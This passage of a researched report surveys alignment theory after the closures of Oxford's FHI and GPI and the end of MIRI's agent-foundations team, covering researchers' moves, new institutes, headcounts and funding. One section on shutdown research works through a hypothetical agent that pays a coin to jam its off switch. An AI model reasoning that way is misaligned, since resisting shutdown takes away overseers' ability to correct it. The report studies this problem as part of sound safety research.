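To save the institute, senior staff considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, transferring to the physics faculty, leaving the university as the governance team had done, or appointing a chief executive to manage the institute while Bostrom directed the research. None of this happened. Many of them were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford, and some suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the move to physics.

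In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, heard about the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come to take back his computer.

### Why did Oxford close FHI?

Oxford has said little about why it closed FHI. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided on the closure as part of that process. The university acknowledged the institute's "important contribution" and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. Another short statement, which a reader copied into the discussion under *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, called the decision difficult but gave no reason either.

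The only specific reason attributed to the university comes from Bostrom, who told Ough that Oxford had said it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. He also said that when he asked about the 1996 email, officials told him it had played no part. Oxford has not contradicted him, but it answered Ough's detailed questions by resending the spokesperson's statement, and the chair of the faculty declined an interview.

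Former staff of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blame the faculty of philosophy. In its closing statement, the institute wrote of "increasing administrative headwinds", and Sandberg calls the final years a "gradual suffocation". Bostrom complained of "death by bureaucracy" and of pressure to conform in a philosophy faculty when most of his researchers were not philosophers. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the freezes were meant to throttle the institute. They inferred this motive, and none of them has produced a faculty document that confirms it.

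The bureaucracy prevented some of FHI's work. Early in the pandemic, Jan Kulveit led a project at FHI that forecast the spread of COVID-19, and a philanthropic funder offered money to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world. Part of the money would have paid outside software engineers. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, so the expansion never took place.

There is also good evidence that FHI damaged itself, much of it from people who admired the institute. Sandberg admits that it invested too little in university politics to form a stable relationship with the faculty. It made "serious missteps" in communicating with other parts of Oxford because it misjudged how people would take its messages. Sandberg also thinks that FHI partly failed to replace its informal way of working with a proper structure as it grew. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator,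 wrote that in his time the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

Some of the faculty's complaints were small, such as staff using Gmail instead of the university's email or travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy, which was poorly received. These attempts to bypass the faculty must have made it less willing to help.

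The two organisations also wanted different things from research. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that philosophers valued articles that appeared in prestigious journals and were cited by other academics, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". A don in another department had the impression that the philosophers did not think much of FHI. This impression is second-hand, but it would help explain why the faculty was unwilling to put more effort into an institute that had become larger than the faculty.

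The scandals and Cotton-Barratt's letter came too late to have caused the freeze, which began about two years before Bankman-Fried's collapse and the publication of Bostrom's email. In the discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a commenter who had contributed to a review of FHI's place in Oxford described relations as "already highly dysfunctional" before Bostrom's controversies. The scandals could still have affected the final decision in 2023 by making FHI harder to defend and by removing its director when it most needed a negotiator. During the suspension, Bostrom could not contact his colleagues, and staff told Ough that the university would not discuss the institute's future with anyone else.

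Hostility to effective altruism doesn't explain much by itself either. GPI had the same main funder as FHI, belonged to the same faculty, and employed William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, yet it stayed open for more than a year after FHI closed.

Sandberg's explanation, that FHI outgrew its place at Oxford, fits the dates best, since the freeze followed FHI's fastest growth. In the same online discussion where the university's second statement appeared, he compared Oxford to a coral reef and FHI to a fish that had thrived in a small hole and then grown too big for it. An institute with three researchers could ignore the faculty and do little harm, but by 2019 FHI needed the faculty to process dozens of appointments and large grants, and had done little to win its goodwill. This explanation also agrees with what Oxford reportedly told Bostrom about bandwidth.

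However, most of this evidence comes from FHI's side. Ough's sources were mainly FHI people, and *Asterisk* receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest funder. Ough discloses this and reports plenty that is unflattering to the institute, but the faculty has not published its own account of what went wrong.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that FHI closed because its funders wanted quicker results or because its researchers had lost faith in their work. Bostrom did come to regret staying at Oxford, and told Ough he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when the faculty was adding new rules and procedures.

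### The Global Priorities Institute

GPI opened in January 2018 as a more conventional academic institute. Its philosophers, economists and, later, psychologists asked how someone who wants to do as much good as possible should choose between causes. They wrote about how much weight to give to people in the far future, how to act on tiny chances of enormous benefits, and whether anyone can foresee the long-run effects of their actions.

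The Global Priorities Institute did well by ordinary academic standards. According to its closing page, its philosophers published in leading journals such as *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*. Economists affiliated with it published in the *American Economic Review* and *Econometrica*. It held 20 academic workshops, and graduates of its training programme for young economists went on to universities including Stanford, MIT and Chicago. It also allowed disagreement about its central ideas. David Thorstad, a philosopher there, published papers arguing that others had overestimated the value of reducing extinction risk, and that AI was less likely to improve itself explosively than many people feared.

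According to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*, Open Philanthropy provided £2 million to start the institute, and two private donors committed another £2 million. Open Philanthropy lists six general support grants to the institute, totaling $17.6 million.

| Open Philanthropy grant to GPI | Amount |
|---|---|
| Founding grant, with a supplement in 2019 | $3.11 million |
| 2020 | $3.30 million |
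| 2021 | $3.33 million |
| 2022 | $2.30 million |
| February 2023 | $2.51 million |
| October 2023 | $3.08 million |

The list ends almost two years before GPI closed, but this is weak evidence that the funder had withdrawn, because a single grant can pay for several years of work. Open Philanthropy intended its 2021 grant, for example, to last four years, until about 2025, when GPI closed. The institute may therefore have wound down as its funding ran out, but it may equally have had money left or chosen not to apply for more. Funding for this kind of research had become somewhat tighter by then, though GPI also had other donors.

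The philosopher Hilary Greaves directed GPI until 2022, when the economist Eva Vivalt took over. As incoming director, Vivalt planned to revise the institute's research agenda, and the new version gave more room to AI and psychology. Vivalt later resigned for personal reasons, and Adam Bales, a philosopher at GPI who wrote about AI risk, was to serve as acting director. Nobody has said that GPI closed because it lost its director, though the loss may have made it harder for the institute to continue.

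Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), a charity that had helped GPI, was also closing down. It shared offices with GPI and had at times given grants to both Oxford institutes, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2024). Part of Open Philanthropy's last listed grant to GPI went through the charity. In November 2023 its trustees decided to make all the projects it hosted independent, and they expected the charity itself to wind down in 2025 or later. GPI was a university institute and not one of those projects, so the decision didn't require it to close, though it may have lost some practical support.

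GPI's closing page gives the date and says that other researchers will continue many threads of its work, but doesn't explain why the institute closed. The closure attracted little attention. On the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, *barkbellowroar's quick takes* expressed surprise that nobody had mentioned it, given how much GPI had done to make the movement academically respectable.

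GPI closed despite its publications, and even though it seems to have avoided FHI's conflicts. Ough calls it less "zany" than FHI and easier for academics to assess. While it was open, some observers took it as proof that an unusual institute could survive in Oxford's philosophy faculty if it behaved more like a normal academic department. GPI closed without a stated reason, so we should not assume that it closed for the same reasons as FHI.

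### How much of their work was alignment research?

Alignment was a small part of what either institute did. FHI's closing page lists about 60 key papers on subjects from pandemics to alien civilisations, eight of them under the heading of AI safety. Two of those eight are surveys that asked experts when they expected human-level AI. GPI lists about 100 works of philosophy, not counting books, and 13 of them are about risks from AI. Roughly one title in eight at each institute therefore falls under AI safety or AI risk, and fewer deal with alignment itself. These counts are crude, because they don't measure how long each work took and FHI chose which papers to call "key". Neither institute has published a breakdown of its staff by subject.

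FHI's alignment researchers nevertheless had more influence than their number would suggest. Armstrong worked for years on how to build a system that lets people switch it off. In 2010 he proposed making a system indifferent to certain facts about the world. A system that expects neither to gain nor to lose by being switched off has no reason to interfere with the switch. In 2015 he co-wrote a paper on "corrigibility", the property of accepting correction, with Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI. He returned to the problem in 2016 with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether advanced AI needed to be an agent with goals. In 2019 he argued that many separate AI services, each doing a limited task, could provide most of the benefits with less danger.

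Some of FHI's AI safety research was empirical, so counting all of it as lost conceptual work would overstate the loss. Owain Evans and two of the research scholars helped create a test, still used by major developers, of whether language models answer truthfully. Jan Leike, who spent time at FHI, later helped develop the standard method of training language models on human judgements of their answers.

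The clearest example of conceptual alignment research at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a series of papers by Elliott Thornley, who worked on the same problem as Armstrong. In an abstract in GPI's *Working Papers Series*, Thornley says a solution requires an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last two requirements are in tension because an agent that competently pursues almost any goal will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on.

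*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes to remove this incentive by restricting the agent's preferences. The agent would prefer one outcome to another only when it runs for the same length of time in both, so it would have no preference between a short run and a long one.

Suppose that an agent collects coins and has a 50% chance of being switched off early. It will end up with 10 coins if it stops early and 100 if it doesn't. For the price of one coin, it can jam the switch and cut the chance of an early stop to 10%. An agent that simply maximises the coins it expects to collect will compare these two figures:

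- Leave the switch alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55 coins
- Jam the switch: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 99 = 90 coins

It will jam the switch. Thornley's agent won't, because it compares short runs only with short runs and long runs only with long ones. Jamming the switch would leave it with 9 coins instead of 10 in a short run, and 99 instead of 100 in a long one.

Thornley proves a general version of this result. If an agent has preferences only between runs of equal length, and meets some further conditions, it will maximise what it expects to achieve while ignoring how likely each length is. The proof describes how such an agent would behave, but developers would need experiments to find out whether they can train a capable system to have these preferences. GPI published the paper in 2025 as one of its last working papers.

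## Where did the researchers go, and who does the work now?

Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, two members of MIRI's agent foundations team, continued the same research independently after June 2024, but no organisation took over the team. Most other agent foundations research also comes from individuals and very small groups. Two larger alignment theory organisations, Resolution and the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), started in 2026, but their founders came from other institutions and they mostly plan to study other questions.

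### The former MIRI team

Demski asked the public for monthly donations in August 2024, after losing much of the year to MIRI's decision and the search for funding. He preferred being supported by people who already valued his work over regularly justifying it to funders.

His position later improved. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* (2026), grants and donations paid for his research in 2025 and would cover 2026, and he was looking for money for 2027. MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, lists him as an independent researcher in agent foundations. He has also moved away from MIRI's secrecy, which had left him feeling burned out and which he thought slowed research by cutting off outside feedback.

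Demski still works mainly on the tiling problem, particularly the question of when an agent that can modify itself will keep the properties that make it safe. His first paper on the subject after leaving MIRI treated self-modification as a separate class of actions whose effects the agent knows for certain. In his next paper, from 2025, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. For example, a robot crossing a room might damage the computer that controls it. Demski called this an incremental improvement.

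Eisenstat received one of the larger grants for this kind of work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, half of it paid through MIRI and half through Ashgro, a charity that acts as a fiscal sponsor. MIRI had decided against hosting the team as a sponsored group in 2024, but a year later it agreed to receive money for a former member, so its leaders evidently didn't object to every administrative tie with the theorists. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares of MIRI also evaluated applications in that round, though the fund doesn't publish how each of them rated Eisenstat's.

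Eisenstat's main recent result is a theory of concepts called "condensation". *A summary of Condensation* describes concepts as chunks of a larger model of the world, and notes that the division into chunks often seems arbitrary. Eisenstat wants to explain what makes one division better than another. In his essay *Condensation*, Demski contrasts the theory with Claude Shannon's information theory, which is about how to store information efficiently when one has to store all of it. Condensation also takes into account how much of the stored information one has to look up later.

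Suppose a notebook has to record three coin tosses, a, b and c. Some questions will be about a and b, and others about a and c. The notebook needs three bits however it is arranged. A reader has to read all three to answer either question if a single entry mixes the tosses together, but only two if each toss has its own entry. The entry for a helps answer both questions, and a concept plays roughly the same role in a much larger model.

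If well-organised models of the world had to contain matching parts, people could hope to find their own concepts inside an AI system that had learned differently. Most of Demski's hope for the near future comes from this theory. He thinks researchers may soon be able to define agency, alignment and corrigibility in a way that still applies when a system changes its basic picture of what exists.

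Scott Garrabrant's path is harder to follow. MIRI expected the whole team to continue as independent researchers, but the SFF did not name Garrabrant as a recipient in 2025. This doesn't show that Garrabrant left the field, because some former MIRI researchers applied to the fund through a shared organisation, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE).

### The attempt to build a common home

AFFINE grew out of efforts to find the former MIRI team a fiscal sponsor in 2024. One of the people helping had drafted but never published an open letter against MIRI's decision. After talking to the team, this person concluded that the theorists would be better off in their own institution, where they could raise money and choose their research without depending on leaders who had little hope in it. The team had not agreed on a leader or a shared agenda, so the plan was for an umbrella organisation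 that would host individuals.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $165,000 for AFFINE's technical research and $79,000 for its work on algorithm design. The $244,000 total would pay two researchers $120,000 each for a year, with almost nothing left for running an organisation. It was less than half of what Eisenstat's own programme received. The former MIRI researchers continued to apply for money separately, and AFFINE did not become their shared organisation.

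AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) proposed training about 35 new people at a seminar in a Czech chateau, at a cost of $179,520. Mateusz Bagiński, who designed the seminar, had worked under Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another former MIRI researcher, during a fellowship in 2024. Participants didn't need to know anything about AI safety, and they would study a topic until they could teach it to the others. The organisers hoped the programme would produce more people who could think about alignment, explain it to governments and start organisations when money became plentiful. They did not expect it to produce new research.

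Johannes C. Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research, doubted that this would work. In a comment on the proposal, he argued that the organisers had no account of the skills a researcher needs, such as continuing when there is no obvious next step. His students tended to escape into studying mathematics, which is hard but has a clear path. Bagiński replied that the organisers would try to teach these skills, though they didn't expect most participants to acquire them.

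A private donor paid for the seminar. Thirty fellows attended, and Demski was one of the mentors. AFFINE reports that participants responded overwhelmingly positively, but that is not yet evidence that they will do good research. The organisers had wanted up to $1.6 million to support about ten of the fellows for another eleven months, but a month after the seminar they were still hoping to start a longer fellowship. They were asking for enough to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months while they prepared a second seminar for January 2027.

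### Where the Oxford researchers went

Researchers from FHI and GPI had more places to go, partly because fewer of them depended on funding for alignment theory. FHI's AI governance team had already become a separate organisation in 2021. Nick Bostrom now runs the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which continues FHI's work on humanity's long-term future on a much smaller scale. The SFF awarded it $80,000 in 2025.

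William MacAskill of GPI went to Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. On Forethought's fundraising page, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo calls the group "basically a spiritual successor to the FHI" and to a former research team at Open Philanthropy. The comparison fits FHI's work on strategy better than its work on alignment. Forethought asked for $3.9 million in its *2025 Fundraiser* to continue research on preventing coups that use AI and to start on subjects such as digital rights and space governance.

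Jan Kulveit, formerly of FHI, is at the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, for which the SFF recommended $706,000. The Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research, lists Lewis Hammond, also formerly of FHI, among people associated with using existing AI models to align later ones.

### The small theory groups

John Wentworth works on "natural abstractions", an idea close to Eisenstat's. Wentworth thinks the structure of the world makes some concepts useful to almost any mind, so very different minds should arrive at them. If this is right, developers might be able to find an AI system's concept of what a user values and make the system pursue what that concept describes. According to the Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, this line of research, including Eisenstat's part, has the equivalent of one to ten people working on it full-time.

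Newcomers take a long time to catch up with Wentworth. Duleba, formerly of MIRI, began working with him full-time in January 2026, after a career mostly in software engineering. She has spent more of the year studying than having new ideas, and a few hours of his explanations give her about a week of material to study.

Vanessa Kosoy leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which continues the mathematical approach behind infra-Bayesianism. Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS, runs fellowships that bring people from other sciences into alignment. Bagiński was one of its fellows, and AFFINE's organisers have discussed working with it.

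The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and Simplex stay closer to existing AI systems. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy gave ARC $1.25 million over two years to look for techniques that developers could use on current systems and would still work on later ones, according to the Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*. ARC's main idea is the "heuristic argument", which is weaker than a proof but can support an estimate of how a system will behave. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a developer who tries a million inputs will almost certainly miss it. ARC wants to estimate that risk by analysing the model's internal workings. Simplex studies what neural networks represent, using computational mechanics, a theory from physics about what a system has to remember of the past to predict the future. When Resolution's founders announced their organisation in June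 2026, they wrote that ARC and Simplex were both expanding.

Many of these researchers meet at the Iliad conferences, which also give people without a university post somewhere to publish. Demski published his papers on trust through the 2024 and 2025 conferences. The third conference took place in August 2026.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported several of the groups in 2025. It offered some of the money only to match donations that a group raised from others by a deadline.

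| Recipient | Recommended in 2025 | Part that required matching donations |
|---|---|---|
| Principles of Intelligence | $1,014,000 | $994,000 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | none |
| Timaeus | $276,000 | $206,000 |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 | none |
| AFFINE (two grants) | $244,000 | none |
| David Lorell (natural abstractions) | $230,000 | none |
| CORAL | $140,000 | none |

Principles of Intelligence looks like the best-funded group here, but only $20,000 of its award was guaranteed. The independent researchers received smaller sums without this condition. Since 2026 they have also been able to apply to Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors share evaluations of projects. Its organisers expected to distribute about $20 million in the first round, and individuals could apply as well as organisations (thezvi, 2026, *Introducing Lightcone Commons*).

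### Resolution

Seven people announced Resolution, then called Sequent, in June 2026. Three came from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. One of them was Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist. The other four came from Timaeus, a nonprofit whose head of research, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in mathematics. The founders want Resolution to have 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years, with its largest office in Berkeley.

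Resolution is largely a merger of existing groups, so not all of its staff are new to the field. The AISI team had been running the Alignment Project, a programme of grants to outside researchers. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the project's first 60 awards and total funding of £27 million. Resolution's founders admit that competing with other groups for experienced researchers may worsen the shortage of them. They don't plan to take on beginners who need a lot of supervision, and they worry that this could leave younger people with fewer opportunities.

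Resolution's founders think that AI companies' experiments are unlikely to show that a superintelligent system will be safe before anyone has trained it. Developers can watch how a system behaves in training and tests, but they need a reason to expect the same behaviour in situations they don't control. Resolution is looking for such reasons in two places.

Timaeus is working on a better theory of how training shapes a neural network. Many different settings of a network can fit the same data, and Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that studies these settings, to understand which of them training tends to find. Such a theory might help developers decide when to intervene in training, but not what to teach the network.

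The other is the "asymptotic guarantee", a proof that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level, given enough training and data. Irving is known for work on one such method, debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides who wins. Even if theorists can show that the best strategy in a debate is safe, practical training might never lead the systems to it, so the theory of debate also needs a theory of learning. Resolution does not aim to prove guarantees for real neural networks. Its proofs will rest on assumptions that actual training may not meet exactly, and it plans to use experiments to bring training closer to meeting them.

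Agent foundations concerns agents of any design, whereas Resolution works with neural networks and tries to make their training more trustworthy. Its founders list agent foundations as one topic within game theory, one of their five areas of interest, and they have not committed to covering all five. They expect some ideas from long-horizon programmes to be useful sooner if researchers apply them to existing language models. This could give agent foundations a practical use it has lacked, but only for some of its questions. Resolution offered one researcher a post in agent foundations. The researcher says Resolution then withdrew the offer because it feared the researcher's public political opinions would make it harder to hire others.

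In July, Resolution published *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient Giving promised $108 million outright and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, called it the funder's "biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The unconditional part alone is about 180 times the SFF's award to Eisenstat. Some of the money will go to researchers outside Resolution, though the founders describe that budget as small.

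The grant lets researchers be more patient in some ways than MIRI's theorists could be in their last years there. Research directors will have considerable freedom to choose their subjects and hire their own teams, and the founders intend to pursue many ideas at once because any of them could fail. But the founders think superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and their plans rely on AI systems to speed up the research. A theorist with a question that might take twenty years to answer would need to show that part of it could matter much sooner.

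Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that any organisation like this can succeed. In a debate with Irving at the Iliad conference in August, he said that aligning superintelligence was probably beyond today's human institutions or anything close to them (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Irving signalled strong disagreement. Both take theory seriously, so their dispute is largely about how hard the problem is.

### The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence

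The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) started in August 2026 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Two of its three founders, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, are cryptographers. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The third founder, Adam Tauman Kalai, left OpenAI's safety team to help start the institute.

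RESI's founders take cryptography as their model. People once designed codes by trial and error, repairing each one after somebody broke it. Cryptographers then defined security precisely and invented methods that met those definitions under stated mathematical assumptions. RESI hopes to do the same for AI, with definitions of safety that developers can use before they build a system. It also wants to prove which kinds of safety are impossible, and to learn whether safe components stay safe when people combine them with other software and institutions.

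This research is fully conceptual. Like logical induction, it defines success by what no efficient opponent can do. But RESI's founders don't start from a theory of agency. A cryptographer can prove that a code resists every attacker with limited computing power without explaining how any attacker thinks. Similarly, a guarantee about an AI system might limit what the system can do, whatever its goals are. Agent foundations researchers want to understand those goals and how they change, partly because they doubt that external limits will hold against something much more intelligent than the people who set them.

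The analogy with cryptography may also fail at the first step, because cryptographers could say fairly exactly what an attacker must not learn, but nobody can say as exactly what a superintelligent system must not do. RESI's founders regard finding such definitions as part of the work. They expect definitions and partial results to be useful before the research is finished, and plan to use AI tools throughout.

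RESI has said less than Resolution about its size and plans. At launch, it had not decided the subjects or leaders of its working groups, but it suggested several possible subjects, including ways to check work that people delegate to AI, systems built from separate modules, and legal mechanisms. It also plans to bring in economists and lawyers and to have regular visitors from AI companies.

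## Have staff and funding really fallen?

Agent foundations probably has fewer researchers than at the start of 2024, and much less money than MIRI spent in 2020. Alignment theory as a whole hasn't visibly shrunk, but the rest of AI safety has grown so much faster that theorists now make up a far smaller share of the field than in 2020. All the figures behind these conclusions are rough, and some depend on the size of a few very small groups.

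### How to count researchers

A field's capacity is the sum, over everyone in it, of the share of working time that each person spends on it:

C = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ

Here f is 1 for someone who works on the problem full time and 0.2 for someone who spends one day a week on it. The result is in full-time equivalents (FTE). A group with two full-time researchers, two half-time researchers and a student who spends one day a week on the problem has five members and a capacity of 3.2 FTE.

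The total also depends on which work we include. Three definitions are useful:

- agent foundations, including Vanessa Kosoy's learning theory and John Wentworth's natural abstractions
- all alignment theory, which adds subjects such as proofs about training methods, ARC's heuristic arguments and formal work on systems that accept correction
- alignment theory plus the kind of philosophy and strategy that FHI and GPI did at Oxford

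Reclassifying research can change the total by more than closing an organization does. The 2023 survey *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* listed three plans for building safer kinds of AI system under "theory", with about 17 FTE between them. Later editions gave such work its own category. Comparing only the "theory" headings would therefore show a drop of about 17 FTE, even if nobody had left. Research on cooperation between AI systems, and between AI systems and people, is another borderline case. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) estimates it at 21 to 110 FTE in total, which may be more than the rest of theory combined.

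### What the headcounts show

One way to measure staff across the whole of AI safety is to estimate each organisation's staff from its website and add up the estimates. In 2022 this method gave about 300 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 100 in other work, such as policy. In 2025 it gave about 600 and 500.

The 2025 list has obvious errors. It includes Apart Research twice and gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley 10 FTE, whereas a researcher there estimated 18. It also leaves out many Chinese groups, most independent researchers, and academics who work on safety without calling it that. It gives only one staff figure per organisation, so it can't show whether an institute grew or shrank while it stayed open.

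The list gives 10 FTE for agent foundations in 2016, all at MIRI. New groups raise the total to 12 in 2020 and 18 at the start of 2024, and it falls to 8 after MIRI's team has gone. These numbers are uncertain. The list gives the research group Dovetail 5 FTE, but Dovetail's founder, commenting on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, put its average for 2024 at 2. Using that figure, agent foundations fell from 15 to 5 during 2024. The list's figure of 10 for the team that MIRI parted with may also be too high.

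The fall looks larger than it was because the list omits former MIRI researchers who became independent, although at least two of them continued the same research. Adding Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell brings the 2025 total to between 9 and 12, close to the 2020 figure, which excludes researchers who were independent then. A fall since early 2024 is therefore likely, but counting a few more or fewer people would change its size considerably.

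For alignment theory as a whole, the best source is the yearly Shallow Review. The latest edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), divides the field into lines of research and estimates the FTE working on most of them. The reviewers used only public information and spent about two hours on each entry. Adding up the theory entries, without those on cooperation or safer designs, gives these totals:

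- 2023: 28 to 32 FTE
- 2024: 13.5 to 85.5 FTE
- 2025: 14 to 73 FTE

The last two ranges are too wide to show a trend, mostly because of entries marked "1–10", which could mean one person or a whole institute. Dovetail's entry was also "1–10" until its founder corrected it to 2. If the typical "1–10" means two or three people, the total would be about 22 to 30 in 2024 and 20 to 31 in 2025, close to the figure for 2023. The field's size would then have held steady, but one correction is weak evidence for that assumption.

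The totals have other problems. The 2025 edition gives no estimate for agent foundations, though it names eight people there. Demski also appears under another entry, on agents that modify themselves, and Wentworth and Lorell appear under both natural abstractions and corrigibility, so adding the entries may count some people's time twice. Part-time work is hard to convert into FTE. In 2023, research on the causes of agents' behaviour had between 4 and 8 FTE, depending on how one counted the time of PhD students who worked on it part-time. Unpaid work can also add to the staff total without adding to the funding total. The 2024 edition lists 3 FTE and no announced grants for a group of self-funded researchers and volunteers who look for dishonesty in language models.

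Long-horizon conceptual work is especially easy to miss. Arb Research admits that the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that could already become a paper. The 2024 edition left out exploratory research that had no published manifesto. Someone who spent the year on a definition that failed might not be counted. The true totals are probably higher, but nobody can tell whether the uncounted part has grown or shrunk.

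The Shallow Review leaves out strategy, so the data on Oxford-style work are even poorer. The 2025 list puts the Centre for the Governance of AI, once a team at FHI, at 40 FTE, about as many people as all of FHI had at its peak. If governance research counts as Oxford-style work, much of what Oxford lost has moved elsewhere and grown. Excluding governance, the main successor is Forethought, with about 8 FTE.

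The table brings these estimates together. Every number is an approximate FTE figure, and "gap" means that the available figures don't support an estimate.

| Definition | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 10 | 12 | 15–18 in January; 5–8 by December, plus independents | 9–12, including four independents (2025 figure) |
| All alignment theory | 10–20 | 12–22 | 14–86 | 14–73 (2025 figure), plus new hires |
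| Theory plus Oxford-style philosophy and strategy | gap | about 50, plus GPI | gap | 22–81 (2025 figure), plus new hires |

In the second row, the higher figures for 2016 and 2020 include ten technical safety researchers at FHI, some of whom did experiments. In the third row, the 2020 figure includes all of FHI's staff, but the 2025 figure leaves out the governance researchers. The apparent fall since 2020, which is clearest if the true 2025 figure is near the bottom of its range, may therefore be partly due to this difference in who was counted.

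### How a steady field loses share

A field can keep all its researchers and still become a smaller part of AI safety. Suppose there were 20 theorists in 2022, when technical AI safety had 300 FTE, and the same 20 in 2025, when it had 600:

- 2022: 20 ÷ 300 = 6.7%
- 2025: 20 ÷ 600 = 3.3%

This is relative decline without absolute decline, and it can happen even while a subfield is growing. If the number of theorists had risen by half, to 30, their share would still have fallen to 5%. If theory grows by a fraction h each year and the whole field by g, theory's share after t years is its starting share multiplied by ((1 + h) ÷ (1 + g))ᵗ. The number of FTE on the 2025 list fits growth of about 21% a year. At that rate, a subfield that doesn't grow loses half its share in a little over three and a half years.

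The real figures fit this pattern. The organisations on the 2025 list that already existed in 2020 have about 154 FTE, and those active in 2025 have 620. The share of agent foundations therefore fell from about 8% to 1.5–2%. On the smaller estimates for 2025, the share of alignment theory fell from 8–14% to 3–5%, although the number of theorists may well have risen. The 2020 total uses 2025 staff figures for organisations that are still open. Many of them have probably grown since 2020, so the field was probably smaller then than 154 FTE, and the theorists' share of it larger than these figures show.

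Much of the growth has been inside AI companies. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents work, "in some sense", on routinely adjusting models until their answers are acceptable. That is almost seven times the highest possible total for theory in the same review. Many of these people would never have become theorists, so hiring them took no one away from conceptual work. But the growth affects newcomers' choices, because most of the jobs, supervisors and colleagues are now outside conceptual work.

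### What happened to the money

Funding should be easier to track than staff because the main funders publish their grants, but the published totals don't form a single series. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* covers 2024 and separates AI safety from the funders' other causes. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest published in 2026, covers 2025 and gives expected totals for 2026.

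| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $63.6M | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | gap | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | gap | $0 | $250M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13.2M | $35M | $30M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4M | gap | gap |

Money for AI safety has clearly grown a great deal. Coefficient Giving's figure for AI safety grants rose sixfold in a year, partly because the 2025 figure covers more than the 2024 one. It counts the published grants of two whole funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more generally. Still, changes in scope can hardly explain the whole increase. The expected totals are also rough. Longview's, for instance, is double what it moved in the first half of 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives small grants to individuals and new projects, hasn't published a payout report for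 a long time. The missing data matter because the fund is more important to independent theorists than its size suggests.

Agent foundations received little of this funding. In 2025 the SFF recommended about $1.5 million for Eisenstat, Wentworth, Lorell, CORAL and AFFINE together, roughly 4% of its total. Adding Principles of Intelligence and Timaeus, whose work is broader, brings this to $2.8 million, or 8%, some of it conditional on matching donations. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists grants that groups publicly announced in 2023 and 2024. These came to $238,000 for Kosoy's research, Dovetail and a third small agent foundations project combined, compared with $10.3 million for FAR, a nonprofit that tests how robust AI models are.

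MIRI alone spent $7.7 million in 2020, about five times the SFF's $1.5 million, but funding for agent foundations has probably fallen by less than that. MIRI's spending also covered the engineers on its other programme, administration and its move out of Berkeley, and the SFF is not the only funder of agent foundations today. The $1.5 million does roughly match the headcount, since it would pay for about twelve people at the $120,000 a year that AFFINE budgeted for each researcher. Funding has therefore fallen further than the number of researchers, because a few independent researchers cost much less than an institute.

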